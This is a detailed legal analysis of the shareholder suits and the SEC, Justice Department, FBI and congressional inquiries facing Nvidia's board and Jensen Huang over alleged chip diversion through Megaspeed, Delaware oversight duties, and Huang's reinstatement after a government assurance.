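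Both kinds of oversight claim require bad faith. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job, so carelessness is not enough, however large the loss. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. Its directors were not liable because they had set up a reasonable reporting system, even though it had failed.

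For years, almost any compliance programme was enough to defeat an oversight claim. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the courts more demanding. Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream, and three people died after a listeria outbreak linked to its products. Its managers ran food safety programmes and had received positive listeria tests, but the board had no committee or regular process for receiving food safety reports. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the suit to proceed, holding that managers' compliance work was not enough by itself and that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor "mission critical" compliance risks at board level.

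The Court of Chancery applied the duty of oversight to Boeing's directors in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people. The directors regularly discussed production and costs, but shareholders alleged that the board had no committee or routine for monitoring aircraft safety, and that it treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The court let both claims proceed, and the directors settled before trial for $237.5 million.

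In 2023, the Court of Chancery issued two rulings in a shareholder suit over sexual harassment at McDonald's, whose board had dismissed its chief executive in 2019 for a relationship with an employee. In January, the court held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. An officer must gather information within their area of responsibility and report serious warning signs upwards. In March, the court dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded once they knew about the problem. A response can protect directors even if it comes late or works badly.

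### Whether the board monitored export compliance

Export compliance is about as central to Nvidia as food safety was to Blue Bell. The company's most valuable products are subject to export controls, and the government can cut off entire markets. A judge would very likely treat export compliance as mission critical.

The shareholders would need to show that the board had no real system for monitoring compliance with export controls. The board created its export control committee four years after the main chip controls began, which helps the shareholders' case, but the law does not require a dedicated committee. If the audit committee or the full board had been receiving regular compliance reports, this part of the claim would probably fail.

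Nvidia's directors very likely discussed export controls, which had repeatedly affected the company's sales and product designs, but what they discussed matters. Boeing's board often discussed the 737 MAX, but allegedly focused on production and neglected safety. Nvidia's board would be in a similar position if it heard how much revenue new export rules would cost but never asked how the company checked where its chips ended up.

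On 4 December, Nvidia said it would file its quarterly report late because of material weaknesses in its internal controls, which also helps the shareholders' case. In *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), the Court of Chancery relied on similar evidence when it let a claim proceed against directors of Kandi Technologies, an electric vehicle maker, who knew of serious, long-standing weaknesses in the company's financial controls and kept relying on the same managers. For Nvidia, it matters when the directors first learned of the weaknesses and whether these affected export compliance.

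### Whether directors ignored warnings

The claim that directors ignored warnings fits the export allegations better, because several public warnings appeared over 13 months. *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door* (Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Steven Tian, 2026) lists some of them, including a May 2026 report in which the short seller Culper Research alleged "uncomfortably close ties" between Huang and the head of Megaspeed. Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so directors may reasonably distrust their reports, but a report this specific would justify asking Huang about it.

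Huang also confirmed under oath to members of the House that by early 2026 he knew of evidence of chip diversion, according to The Straits Times' *Lawyers suing Nvidia seize 'gold mine' in Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

| Date | Warning sign | People publicly known to have been aware |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A Commerce Department official finds a Megaspeed data centre "suspicious", according to Schnipper | The official |
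| May to June 2025 | Investigators request Nvidia's Megaspeed sales records, and Nvidia blocks sales to Megaspeed | Tim Teter, the general counsel, and Huang, by Teter's account |
| 9 October 2025 | The *New York Times* reports the US inquiry into Megaspeed | The public |
| By early 2026 | Huang knows of evidence of chip diversion | Huang |
| May 2026 | Culper Research publishes its report | The public |
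| 29 October 2026 | The *Times* reports the intelligence finding about the Megaspeed executive | The public |

The shareholders must prove bad faith separately for each director. What Huang or Teter knew does not count as the other directors' knowledge, and there is no public evidence that either man told them about the sales block or the signs of diversion. The newspaper reports are better evidence against the whole board, since Nvidia's directors could hardly have missed them.

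The shareholders must then show that the directors chose to do nothing. Nvidia has a reasonable answer for 2025, because its block on sales to Megaspeed looks like a response to a warning. The "no evidence" statement in October 2025 may have reassured the directors further. The shareholders' claim is therefore strongest for the period from early 2026 to October 2026, when Huang knew of evidence of diversion and Culper had publicly questioned his links to Megaspeed. The claim will be difficult if the minutes show that directors discussed either subject and accepted Huang's word, but much stronger if they show that nobody raised Megaspeed all year.

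A close comparison is the shareholder suit against the directors of AmerisourceBergen, a drug wholesaler that had a legal duty to watch for orders suggesting its opioid painkillers were reaching the illegal market. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2022 because a federal judge had cleared the company's compliance system, but found that the allegations would otherwise have supported a claim that the directors ignored warnings. The Delaware Supreme Court revived the suit the following year. Nvidia's shareholders can use the case to argue that a supplier's directors must pay attention to signs that customers are diverting its products. However, AmerisourceBergen had faced years of subpoenas, investigations and lawsuits, a much longer record than Nvidia's.

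### Huang's relationship as an oversight failure

Shareholders have a weaker claim against the other directors over the relationship. When Martha Stewart was investigated over a personal share sale, shareholders of her media company argued that its directors should have monitored her personal finances. The Court of Chancery rejected this argument in *Beam v. Stewart* (2003), even though the company depended heavily on her reputation. Nvidia's directors likewise had no general duty to investigate Huang's private life.

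A relationship with a customer's executive can create a conflict of interest, so it is not purely private. Nvidia needed a way for executives to disclose such conflicts, but a disclosure system can fail if an executive conceals one. According to the *Times*, Huang told the board about the relationship on 8 November 2026, and the directors announced an investigation the same day. Unless they knew earlier, Culper's report seems to be the only warning they could have consciously ignored.

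The dates also affect how serious the conflict was. Megaspeed says the executive left on 30 August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny, and Nvidia had apparently blocked sales two months earlier. A relationship that began after both events would have been a much less serious conflict than one that overlapped with billions of dollars in purchases.

The claim against Huang is stronger. As chief executive, he was responsible for the whole company, and the January 2023 McDonald's ruling required him to report serious warning signs to the board. If he learned of evidence of diversion and did not tell the board, shareholders could allege a breach without proving anything about the relationship. If he also lied to the board about a conflict of interest, they could allege disloyalty without relying on an oversight theory.

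### Demand futility

These claims are for harm to Nvidia, so they belong to the company, and its board normally decides whether to sue. Shareholders can pursue them on the company's behalf if they show demand futility, meaning that the directors could not fairly make that decision. They must show this with specific facts in the complaint, before they can demand internal emails or question witnesses.

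The Delaware Supreme Court set out the current test in *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021). A judge asks three questions about each director:

1. Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
2. Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims?
3. Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such a likelihood?

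A "yes" to any of the questions disqualifies a director, and the suit can proceed if at least half the board is disqualified. Judges look at the board as it stood when the shareholder sued. Nvidia had 11 directors, including Huang, when Jennis filed his complaint, so he needs to disqualify six. Huang is the easiest to disqualify, which leaves five others. Schnipper sued while Huang was off the board. If nobody else had joined or left, the board had ten directors, and Schnipper must disqualify five of them.

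The insider trading allegation could help disqualify directors who sold large amounts of stock, but only if the complaint alleges specific facts suggesting that they traded on confidential information. Ordinary directors' fees do not count as a benefit from misconduct. Plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest bad faith to show a substantial likelihood of liability, so a judge will consider much of the oversight claim at this first stage.

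Jennis relies heavily on the directors' lack of independence from Huang. He argues that each vote to reinstate Huang "confirms that the board acts at his direction". The votes alone are weak evidence of this, because directors could have voted for Huang simply because they believed Nvidia needed him. The same board had accepted his resignation less than two weeks earlier.

Specific personal ties to Huang would be more persuasive. In 2004, the Delaware Supreme Court held in the Martha Stewart litigation that friendship with Stewart and moving in the same social circles did not make directors dependent on her. In *Marchand*, by contrast, a director who had been a Blue Bell executive could not fairly judge the company's chief executive, because he owed his career to the chief executive's family, which had also helped get a college building named after the director. Harvey Jones has served alongside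 Huang since 1993, but long service alone is unlikely to disqualify him.

Delaware made these arguments harder in March 2025, when it passed a law known as SB 21. If a listed company's board has found a director independent under stock exchange rules, judges must now presume that the director has no disqualifying interest in an act or transaction to which the director is not a party. Shareholders can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts". According to Sidley's *Heightened Means Heightened*, the Court of Chancery's first reading of the presumption "shuts down demand futility". Nvidia's shareholders may reply that "act or transaction" does not clearly cover a failure to act. Jennis would find that argument harder to use because he is challenging the decision to rehire Huang.

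### Charter clauses that bar damages for carelessness

Delaware allows a company's charter to protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness, but not for disloyalty, bad faith or improper personal gain. Almost every large Delaware company has such a clause. If Nvidia's charter has the usual one, directors who asked too few questions will owe no damages unless they knew they were neglecting their duty.

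The clause also affects demand futility, since a director faces no substantial likelihood of liability on a claim for which the charter bars damages. Mealey's *Judge Dismisses Derivative Action For Failure To Plead Demand Futility* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Delaware dismissed a suit because the shareholder had not alleged any claim outside the company's clause.

Officers have less protection than directors. Since 2022, Delaware companies have been able to extend these clauses to senior officers, but not for derivative claims. Huang and Kress could therefore owe damages for gross carelessness as executives, even if an outside director would owe nothing for the same carelessness. This exposure does not help the shareholders take control of the lawsuit, because they must still disqualify half the board.

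### California or Delaware

Many Delaware companies have a bylaw requiring shareholders to bring derivative suits in the Court of Chancery. If Nvidia has one and its board enforces it, the suits in California are at risk of dismissal. Schnipper could not refile the Section 14(a) claim in the Court of Chancery, because federal law allows only federal courts to hear such claims.

The Ninth Circuit considered this in *Lee v. Fisher* (2023), a derivative suit against Gap's directors. A divided court enforced Gap's bylaw even though it left the shareholder with nowhere to bring her derivative claim under section 14(a). The majority reasoned that she could still sue under that section for harm to herself. The federal appeals court in Chicago had reached the opposite result in a 2022 case about Boeing, but the Ninth Circuit's decision binds federal judges in California.

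Without such a bylaw, or if the board chose not to enforce it, the suits could proceed in both places. Nvidia's shareholders sued in Delaware in 2023, accusing directors and officers of insider trading over sales to cryptocurrency miners (Montgomery, 2023, *NVIDIA Board, Officers Sued In Del. Over Crypto GPU Crunch*).

When shareholders bring similar suits in different courts, the dismissal of one can block another that is better prepared. In 2018, the Delaware Supreme Court barred a suit by Walmart shareholders who had spent years obtaining company documents, because a federal court in Arkansas had already dismissed a similar suit, filed without those documents, for failing to show demand futility. If a judge in California dismisses Schnipper's complaint for failing to show demand futility, Nvidia will try to use the ruling against other shareholders who make the same claims. Jennis's challenge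 to the reinstatement would be harder to block, because Huang had not yet returned when Schnipper sued.

### Whether deference to Huang could make the directors liable

Sonnenfeld and Tian argue that the board's admiration for Huang exposed it to suits of this kind. They think the directors should have investigated the Megaspeed dealings themselves instead of accepting his description of them as normal. They ask who conducted the review that cleared Megaspeed, whether the reviewers reported to independent directors or to management, and whether the board ever discussed the customer. They published this on 11 November, before Huang's resignation became public and before the board created its export committee.

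The claim that boards cannot simply trust management even when a risk was "unforeseeable or unanticipated" makes the duty of oversight sound stricter than it is. A director who did not foresee a risk may have been inattentive, but liability requires knowingly neglecting a duty. Delaware law also lets directors rely in good faith on information from officers. Deference to a successful founder therefore creates liability only if the directors had a specific reason to distrust him and consciously ignored it.

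Past cases favour the directors. In the 1996 *Caremark* decision, the court called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Courts have considered hundreds of these claims since then and dismissed most of them. Plaintiffs have succeeded somewhat more often since *Marchand*, but usually in cases involving deaths, a long history of violations or serious failures in financial controls. Cases that survive a motion to dismiss tend to settle, as Boeing's did, so few directors have had to defend their oversight at trial.

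Reed Kathrein, a lawyer at Hagens Berman, thinks the derivative cases are particularly strong, partly because the board brought Huang back, according to The Straits Times. That decision raises different issues from the board's earlier monitoring. Kathrein's firm is looking for institutional investors to represent in the securities case, so he stands to benefit if Nvidia's legal problems appear serious.

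The board's minutes could settle much of this disagreement. Delaware lets shareholders inspect certain company records if they have a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing. SB 21 limited most inspections to formal documents, such as minutes and presentations to the board, and made it harder to get emails. Those formal documents may be enough here. The shareholder in *Marchand* relied on the lack of any discussion of food safety in Blue Bell's minutes, and minutes that never mention Megaspeed would help Nvidia's shareholders in the same way.

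### Export controls as the larger risk

Kevin LaCroix, a lawyer who writes The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' and officers' liability, thinks the attention to Huang's private conduct has obscured a bigger problem. He argues that Nvidia's troubles ultimately come from US export controls and Chinese efforts to get round them, and he sees such controls as a growing source of claims against directors and officers. The blog's *Geopolitics, Export Controls, and D&O Risk* (2026) made the same point in March about a securities class action against the server maker Super Micro.

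His closest parallel to Nvidia is Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories. In October 2026, a shareholder filed a derivative suit in the Court of Chancery challenging the board's oversight of export controls on one of the company's key products. The company had agreed in February to pay the Commerce Department $252.5 million to settle allegations about shipments to China between November 2020 and July 2022. Applied Materials (2026) attributed the shipments to a misunderstanding of how the export regulations applied.

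The shareholder suing Applied Materials can point to a definite loss of $252.5 million and a government allegation about the company's own shipments. Nvidia has paid no penalty over Megaspeed, and the suspected diversion happened after Nvidia had sold the chips. However, Nvidia's directors would find it harder than Applied's to answer an accusation of bad faith by saying they misunderstood complicated rules, which is a good defence, because the press had been reporting suspicions about this customer since October 2025.

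LaCroix's emphasis also makes sense for the suits against Nvidia's board. The directors may have had no way of knowing about a relationship that Huang concealed, but they knew that the company's chips were subject to export controls and that the government was investigating a major customer. The relationship would matter much more to the oversight claims if documents showed that Huang had used his position to weaken the checks on Megaspeed and that other directors knew.

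## The SEC, criminal and congressional inquiries

The government can demand Nvidia's internal emails, which shareholders suing the company cannot yet do. The Justice Department has confirmed that it is investigating Megaspeed, and Congress has questioned Huang in public. Information about the SEC's inquiry comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters, and even less is known about the FBI's.

### Accounting and disclosure at the SEC

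The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the SEC's inquiry in mid-November but could not establish its focus. On 20 November, Reuters reported that the agency was examining possible accounting issues, without specifying them (Tangermann 2026, *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”*). The *New York Times* said the next day that the inquiry was at an early stage. *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (Hürriyet Daily News) notes that it could end without charges. The inquiry reportedly covers Nvidia's disclosures about questionable chip sales in Asia (Rogelberg 2026, *Trump’s 'assurance' to Nvidia’s board over national security*).

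A customer's illegal re-export does not make the original sale fictitious, so Nvidia could have booked the revenue correctly even if Megaspeed diverted every chip. The harder accounting questions are whether Nvidia misreported where its revenue came from and whether it should have warned investors about possible penalties.

Unlike private investors, the SEC does not have to prove reliance or loss. It must show scienter to prove fraud under Rule 10b-5, but a company can break the rules on accurate reports, records and internal controls without intending to. The SEC can seek fines and repayment of profits, and can ask a court to bar someone from running a public company, which would matter far more to Huang than a fine.

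In 2022 Nvidia settled with the SEC for $5.5 million, without admitting or denying the findings, over its failure to disclose how much cryptocurrency mining had lifted sales of its gaming chips. The investors in *Ohman* sued over much the same subject and settled for $290 million, more than 50 times as much. An SEC fine may therefore cost Nvidia less than the lawsuits that the agency's findings support.

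### The late quarterly report

Nvidia's notice of 4 December that its quarterly report would be late gave the SEC several new leads. The company said that senior managers had failed to report relationships as its policies required. It also said that staff had not escalated the outcomes of earlier internal reports about a former executive officer (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"*). Nvidia is rechecking whether certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan complied with American rules.

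The board's audit committee concluded that investors could no longer rely on management's assessment of financial controls in the last annual report, or on the auditor PwC's report on those controls. MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026) quotes Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, who took the notice to mean that the weaknesses had not caused any misstatement in the accounts. That reading was fair as of 4 December, but Nvidia had not finished its reviews and said that the weaknesses "could result in a material misstatement".

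A restatement would put Huang and Kress at greater personal financial risk. If misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts, the SEC can make the chief executive and finance chief repay certain bonuses and profits from share sales. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), a case unconnected with Huang, the Ninth Circuit held that they must repay the money even if someone else committed the misconduct. Nvidia restated three years of accounts after a 2006 review of its stock option grants, but it has announced no restatement this time.

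### The corrected filings on Huang's trusts

*Nvidia admits its SEC filings describing Jensen Huang’s $26 billion tax shielding* (Edwards, 2026) reports another correction. The $26 billion in the title is the value of the shares Huang moved into six companies starting in March 2025, and the tax saving is much smaller. Huang and his wife then put stakes in those companies into trusts that can pass future gains to heirs largely free of estate tax. The first round is on track to save about $160 million, according to Raw Story's *Cryptic code names exposed behind Trump pal's plan* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* investigation.

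The strategy is legal, but earlier Form 4s, the reports that company insiders file when their shareholdings change, misidentified who owned the six companies. Nvidia filed a correction after the *Times* asked about them. Huang's spokesperson acknowledged "an error in the original Form 4" and said the form was meant to disclose the trusts.

The Form 4 error has little bearing on the main claims. Insiders are legally responsible for their own Form 4s, even when their company prepares them. The SEC can penalise mistakes without proving intent, but the fines are small. In a 2024 crackdown on late ownership reports, individuals paid between $10,000 and $200,000. The transfers moved shares into a trust and were not market sales, so they do not support the insider trading allegation in the derivative suit. At most, the correction gives plaintiffs another example of unreliable disclosure about Huang.

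### The Justice Department's Megaspeed investigation

The Commerce and Justice departments confirmed the criminal investigation in a joint statement. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that Commerce began examining Megaspeed in 2024, after its own monitoring raised concerns. Chastain's *DOJ Targets Alleged NVIDIA Chip Pipeline to China Involving Megaspeed* (2026), an article on a conservative legal blog, reports that by 8 December prosecutors were alleging that Megaspeed and its Chinese customers had obtained restricted Nvidia technology through an elaborate evasion scheme.

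Nvidia's own status in the investigations is known only from unnamed sources. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters on 1 December that prosecutors had subpoenaed Nvidia but were treating it as a witness (AsiaOne, *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes*, 2026). A source also told McGreevy, Gibson and Spunt that Nvidia was not the target (*DOJ serves Nvidia subpoenas related to alleged Chinese spy's data center company*, 2026). However, Rogelberg had written a week earlier that the Justice Department was investigating what Nvidia knew about the alleged smuggling.

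These accounts can both be right. Prosecutors need to know what Nvidia knew to show how Megaspeed deceived it, if it did. An elaborate scheme would support Nvidia's defence, since a buyer has less reason to hide its plans from a complicit seller. But being a witness does not protect a company from prosecution, and prosecutors can change their minds after reading its documents.

The subpoenas also cover the alleged diversion of products made by Super Micro, which uses Nvidia's chips in its servers, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe*. Nvidia's board is separately investigating a former executive vice president's relationship with a former Super Micro sales leader. The relationship matters legally if it affected sales or gave someone at Nvidia early knowledge of diversion, but no public evidence shows that it did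 either.

### When a seller is liable for a customer's diversion

Selling advanced AI chips to a company in Singapore does not normally require an American licence, but it does if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Nvidia's assurance that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders therefore matters to export enforcement as well as to the investor suits. If Megaspeed had a Chinese parent, whoever exported the chips to it without a licence, whether Nvidia or a server maker that resold them, could owe civil penalties despite believing that the sale was lawful.

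If the sale needed no licence, the seller's liability depends mainly on what it knew. The export regulations forbid anyone to sell or service controlled goods knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Knowledge includes awareness that a violation is highly probable, which officials can infer from a seller's conscious disregard of facts or deliberate avoidance of them. A seller that sees warning signs cannot protect itself by not asking questions. In May 2025, the Commerce Department published a list of these signs for AI chips, including a data centre that lacks the power or cooling to run the chips it has ordered.

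Nvidia blocked sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, which limits this exposure because it should have ended direct sales. Investigators will care most about earlier sales, and about whether Commerce officials told Nvidia about their concerns in 2024. If they did, every later sale is harder to defend. Nvidia could also break the rules after the block by repairing or supporting chips it knew had been diverted.

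In a criminal case, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant acted wilfully. In *United States v. Mousavi* (2010), a case about sanctions on Iran, the Ninth Circuit took this to mean knowing that the conduct was unlawful. A company can be guilty of a crime that an employee committed at work, at least partly for the company's benefit.

| | Civil case | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|
| Brought by | Commerce Department | Justice Department |
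| State of mind | None for an unlicensed export; knowledge for a licence-free sale to a buyer who diverts the goods | Wilfulness |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Maximum fine per violation | About $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher | $1 million, or twice the gain or loss if that is higher |
| Other penalties | Loss of the right to export | Up to 20 years in prison for individuals |

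The maximum civil penalty rises with the value of the sale. If all $4.8 billion of the purchases that the *Times* attributed to a Megaspeed affiliate had been unlawful sales by Nvidia, the limit would be $9.6 billion. No agency has made such an allegation, and actual penalties, such as Applied Materials' $252.5 million, have been far lower. Cadence, which makes chip design software, agreed in 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. It admitted that employees knew who the real customer was.

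Losing the right to export would hurt Nvidia more than any of these fines, but the government would be reluctant to impose that penalty on a company so important to the American economy.

Companies can reduce civil penalties by reporting violations before the government learns of them. Nvidia is probably too late to do this for Megaspeed. If its review finds violations in the Taiwan shipments, it might still get credit for reporting them, unless the Super Micro investigation has already uncovered them.

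Officials also consider the quality of a company's compliance programme. Nvidia first planned for its new compliance chief to report through a committee, but now says the chief will report to Huang and the board, according to Reuters' *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026). Adrian Balfour, who runs the advisory firm Envorso, told Reuters that such dual reporting is normal and that what matters is who can hire and fire the officer and set their pay. Prosecutors would probably also examine who holds those powers, since the officer may have to investigate Huang's dealings with customers.

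### The FBI's inquiry

The FBI gathers evidence, and Justice Department prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. In counterintelligence cases, the FBI tries to find out what a foreign intelligence service did and stop it, and often no one is prosecuted. The press has reported little about the scope of the FBI's Nvidia inquiry. If the intelligence finding about the Megaspeed executive is right, Huang may have been the victim of a foreign intelligence operation.

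A relationship with a foreign agent is not in itself a crime. Prosecutors would need evidence of a further act, such as knowingly passing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government, which carries up to 15 years in prison, or lying to federal agents, which normally carries up to five. No authority has accused Huang of either.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright confirmed on 4 December that Huang had held a security clearance through the Energy Department, which revoked it when Huang resigned, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026). Federal rules require clearance holders to report close and continuing relationships with foreign nationals. Whether Huang had to report his relationship with the executive depends on when he held the clearance, when the relationship took place and the executive's nationality. People who fail to report usually lose their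 clearance, while knowingly lying on a clearance form is a crime.

### Huang's testimony to Congress

Huang appeared before Congress twice in the first week of December, and Teter, the general counsel, appeared once. ABC News reports that Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he had not disclosed his affair with the Megaspeed executive to the board, and acknowledged that people had smuggled Nvidia's chips to China. Plaintiffs can now cite his testimony instead of anonymous sources to show that the relationship existed.

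Huang's acknowledgement of smuggling is less damaging than it sounds, because knowing that some chips reach China illegally is different from knowing that a particular customer is sending them there. However, Reuters reported three days before the hearing that Huang had said there was no evidence of chip diversion. Lawyers will compare the exact wording and dates of the two statements. Tonya Robinson, a former chief legal officer of Vanguard, thinks the hearing left important questions about export compliance and Megaspeed unresolved (Robinson, 2026, *A trillion-dollar day is not a governance verdict*).

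Lying to a congressional investigation is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, even if the witness is not under oath. Huang and Teter disagree about when Huang learned of the sales block, but that would become a criminal matter only if prosecutors could prove that one of them knowingly lied. The questioning is likely to continue because Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

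### How the inquiries help private plaintiffs

Huang's return made his testimony more useful against Nvidia. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, plaintiffs can use an employee's statement against the employer if it concerned the employee's job and was made while they worked there. Huang testified as chief executive. If he had still been out of the company, plaintiffs could have used his testimony against him, but would have found it harder to use against Nvidia.

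The notice of 4 December may help investors get round the *Hewlett-Packard* ruling, which held that an executive's breach of an ethics code does not make the code a false statement. Management's conclusion that Nvidia's financial controls were effective is a much more concrete claim, and the company has now told investors not to rely on it. By law, the chief executive and finance chief must certify annual reports, and Huang presumably knew about any relationship he had failed to report. The investors would still have to show that he understood that this undermined the controls, and that the error affected the share price. Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% on 4 December after a report that the filing would probably be late. That was three weeks after the class period ended, but people who bought during the period and still held their shares could try to claim for the fall.

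The failure to escalate internal reports is harder for the shareholders suing the directors to use. It shows that Nvidia's reporting system worked badly, but it also suggests that the board never received the warnings, in which case the directors could not have consciously ignored them.

Investors will also want the documents that Nvidia gives to prosecutors and the SEC. Judges in the Enron and WorldCom cases let investors have such documents early, but the Ninth Circuit has read the freeze on discovery strictly. Once the freeze ends, Nvidia may have trouble keeping even its lawyers' findings private. In *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that a company that voluntarily gives privileged documents to the government loses the privilege against everyone else. Nvidia's independent directors must therefore decide how much of their investigation to share with the government,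 since cooperation could reduce penalties but could also give private plaintiffs a detailed account of what went wrong.

Criminal investigations can also slow private suits, because prosecutors often ask judges to pause civil discovery so that defendants cannot use it to learn about the criminal case. If Megaspeed were convicted, investors would have strong evidence that it diverted chips, though not of what Nvidia knew.

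## What the reinstatement and Trump's assurance changed

Nvidia's directors gained a legal defence by relying on the government's assurance when they reinstated Huang, but they also gave shareholders a new decision to challenge. In a Reuters explainer from 24 November, *Nvidia and Board Still Face Legal Risks After Jensen Huang's Return*, Hals (2026) cites legal experts who think Trump's assurance could strengthen the directors' position. The directors can say that they asked the government whether Huang's return would endanger national security and relied on its answer.

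This defence fits Jennis's suit over the reinstatement better than it fits the derivative suit of 11 November. According to Hals, the earlier suit accuses the board of letting Nvidia repeatedly give assurances about Huang's relationship with the Megaspeed executive until the allegations became public.

### What the government told the board

Trump told CNBC on 23 November that the board "did ask for assurance on the national security threat". He said his administration had given "assurances at least with everything we know, and we know a lot". Rogelberg suggests that he meant a guarantee that the board would be exempt from liability, but Trump spoke of a security threat and did not mention liability.

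Trump also told CNBC that he had dialled into a board meeting to argue for Huang's return (Kahn, 2026, *Incompetent or pragmatic?*). Huang later testified that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). So the board may have asked for the assurance, as Trump says, but the administration was also keen to give it.

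Jennis argues that the assurance was worth little because Trump "by his own account, knew little about the intelligence" on the executive and might withdraw his support if new facts emerged. *Trump doubles down on support for Nvidia CEO amid national security concerns* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that Trump has since said he has "a lot of information" behind his view that Huang is fine. A judge would care more about what officials told the directors in private, so minutes showing that intelligence officials briefed the board and answered its questions would help the directors far more than a phone call from the president. But if the briefing was classified, the directors might struggle to prove what it contained.

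### Lipton's argument

Ann Lipton, who teaches corporate law at the University of Colorado, thinks the assurance removed the board's main legal weakness. Lipton told Rogelberg that the directors could have been liable for failing in their oversight or going along with securities fraud if they had not pushed Huang to resign. In Lipton's view, Huang's return became inevitable when the directors saw that they were "no longer going to be legally vulnerable".

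The argument works well for the board's choices in November. Directors may appear to be ignoring a warning if they keep a chief executive after learning that US intelligence believes a foreign spy targeted him. They are much harder to accuse of knowingly neglecting their duty if the same government then tells them he poses no risk.

But the board may still be vulnerable. The assurance leaves the claims about earlier oversight in place, and Jennis sued over the reinstatement itself 11 days after Nvidia announced it.

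### Relying on others under Delaware law

Section 141(e) of Delaware's company statute fully protects directors who rely in good faith on company records or on information from the company's officers, employees and board committees. It also protects good-faith reliance on outside advisers if the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the adviser's professional or expert competence and the adviser was chosen with reasonable care on the company's behalf.

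The first condition is easy to meet if intelligence officials advised the board, because they are experts on foreign spying. It is harder to meet if the advice came mainly from Trump. The second condition fits badly in either case, because the board did not choose the government from among possible advisers. The directors could reply that they selected the only source with access to the intelligence.

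Even if the statute applies, shareholders can challenge the directors' reliance on an expert. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a dispute over Disney's severance payment to its former president, Michael Ovitz, the Delaware Supreme Court said shareholders could do this by showing, for instance, that the directors did not in fact rely on the expert, did not rely in good faith, or missed an issue so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent whatever the expert said. Jennis can support the last argument with the fact that the board hired its own lawyers to investigate and did not wait for them. He says the directors "knew that endorsement was no substitute for their own investigation".

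Trump's financial interest also matters because it is less reasonable to trust an adviser who has a conflict of interest. *Nvidia Brought Jensen Huang Back on Washington's Word* (Jackson, 2026) cites a CNBC count showing that his accounts have traded Nvidia stock at least 103 times since January 2025. The White House says Trump does not direct the trades.

The directors can win without section 141(e), because a government assurance is evidence that they acted in good faith even if it falls outside the statute. In *City of Birmingham v. Good* (2017), shareholders of Duke Energy, a power company that had spilled coal ash into a river, alleged that its directors knew it was colluding with a state regulator to avoid a proper clean-up. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the suit, holding that a regulator's friendliness to business did not show that directors knew of corrupt collusion.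 Jennis would similarly need facts suggesting that Nvidia's directors knew the assurance was unreliable, and Trump's enthusiasm for Huang would not be enough to show that.

### Oversight before November 2026

If directors ignored warnings about Megaspeed in 2025 or early 2026, they could not have been relying on Trump's assurance, which came in November 2026.

The government assured the board only that Huang's return posed no national security risk, not that Nvidia had sold its chips lawfully or that the board had monitored export compliance.

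The government's information may also have been incomplete. Jackson, a lawyer who writes a newsletter, says Megaspeed's affiliates kept buying Nvidia products through middlemen after Nvidia blocked sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. He cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia later gave the Commerce Department an incomplete account of this business. If officials based their view of Huang partly on what Nvidia had told them, the board was partly relying on its own company's account. No public evidence shows whether officials did so.

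The assurance could still help indirectly. For example, if the government has good evidence that no secrets leaked, shareholders will find it harder to claim that the relationship harmed Nvidia through a leak.

### Whether the president's word binds anyone else

Trump cannot waive an investor's claim for damages or a shareholder's right to sue on Nvidia's behalf. Judges may treat his assurance as evidence of what the directors believed, but need not accept that it was correct. State officials, such as California's attorney general, may ignore it.

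Trump appoints the SEC's commissioners, and in February 2025 he signed an executive order placing independent agencies under closer White House supervision. He may be able to influence how hard the SEC pursues Nvidia, but an informal assurance to a board does not legally prevent the commissioners from bringing a case.

Courts rarely hold the federal government to an official's informal word. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired navy welder lost disability benefits because he had followed incorrect advice from a government employee. The Supreme Court refused to make the government pay him. Criminal defendants have a little more protection, because they can sometimes avoid conviction if an authorised official told them that their conduct was legal and they reasonably relied on this. This defence covers only what they did after receiving the advice, so an assurance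 in November 2026 could not excuse a chip sale in 2025.

Jackson reports that Trump said Attorney General Todd Blanche had confirmed the government had no evidence that Huang broke the law. This is reassuring for Huang, but it covers only the evidence the government had at the time, and prosecutors can change their minds. Eight days later, Reuters reported that prosecutors had subpoenaed Nvidia.

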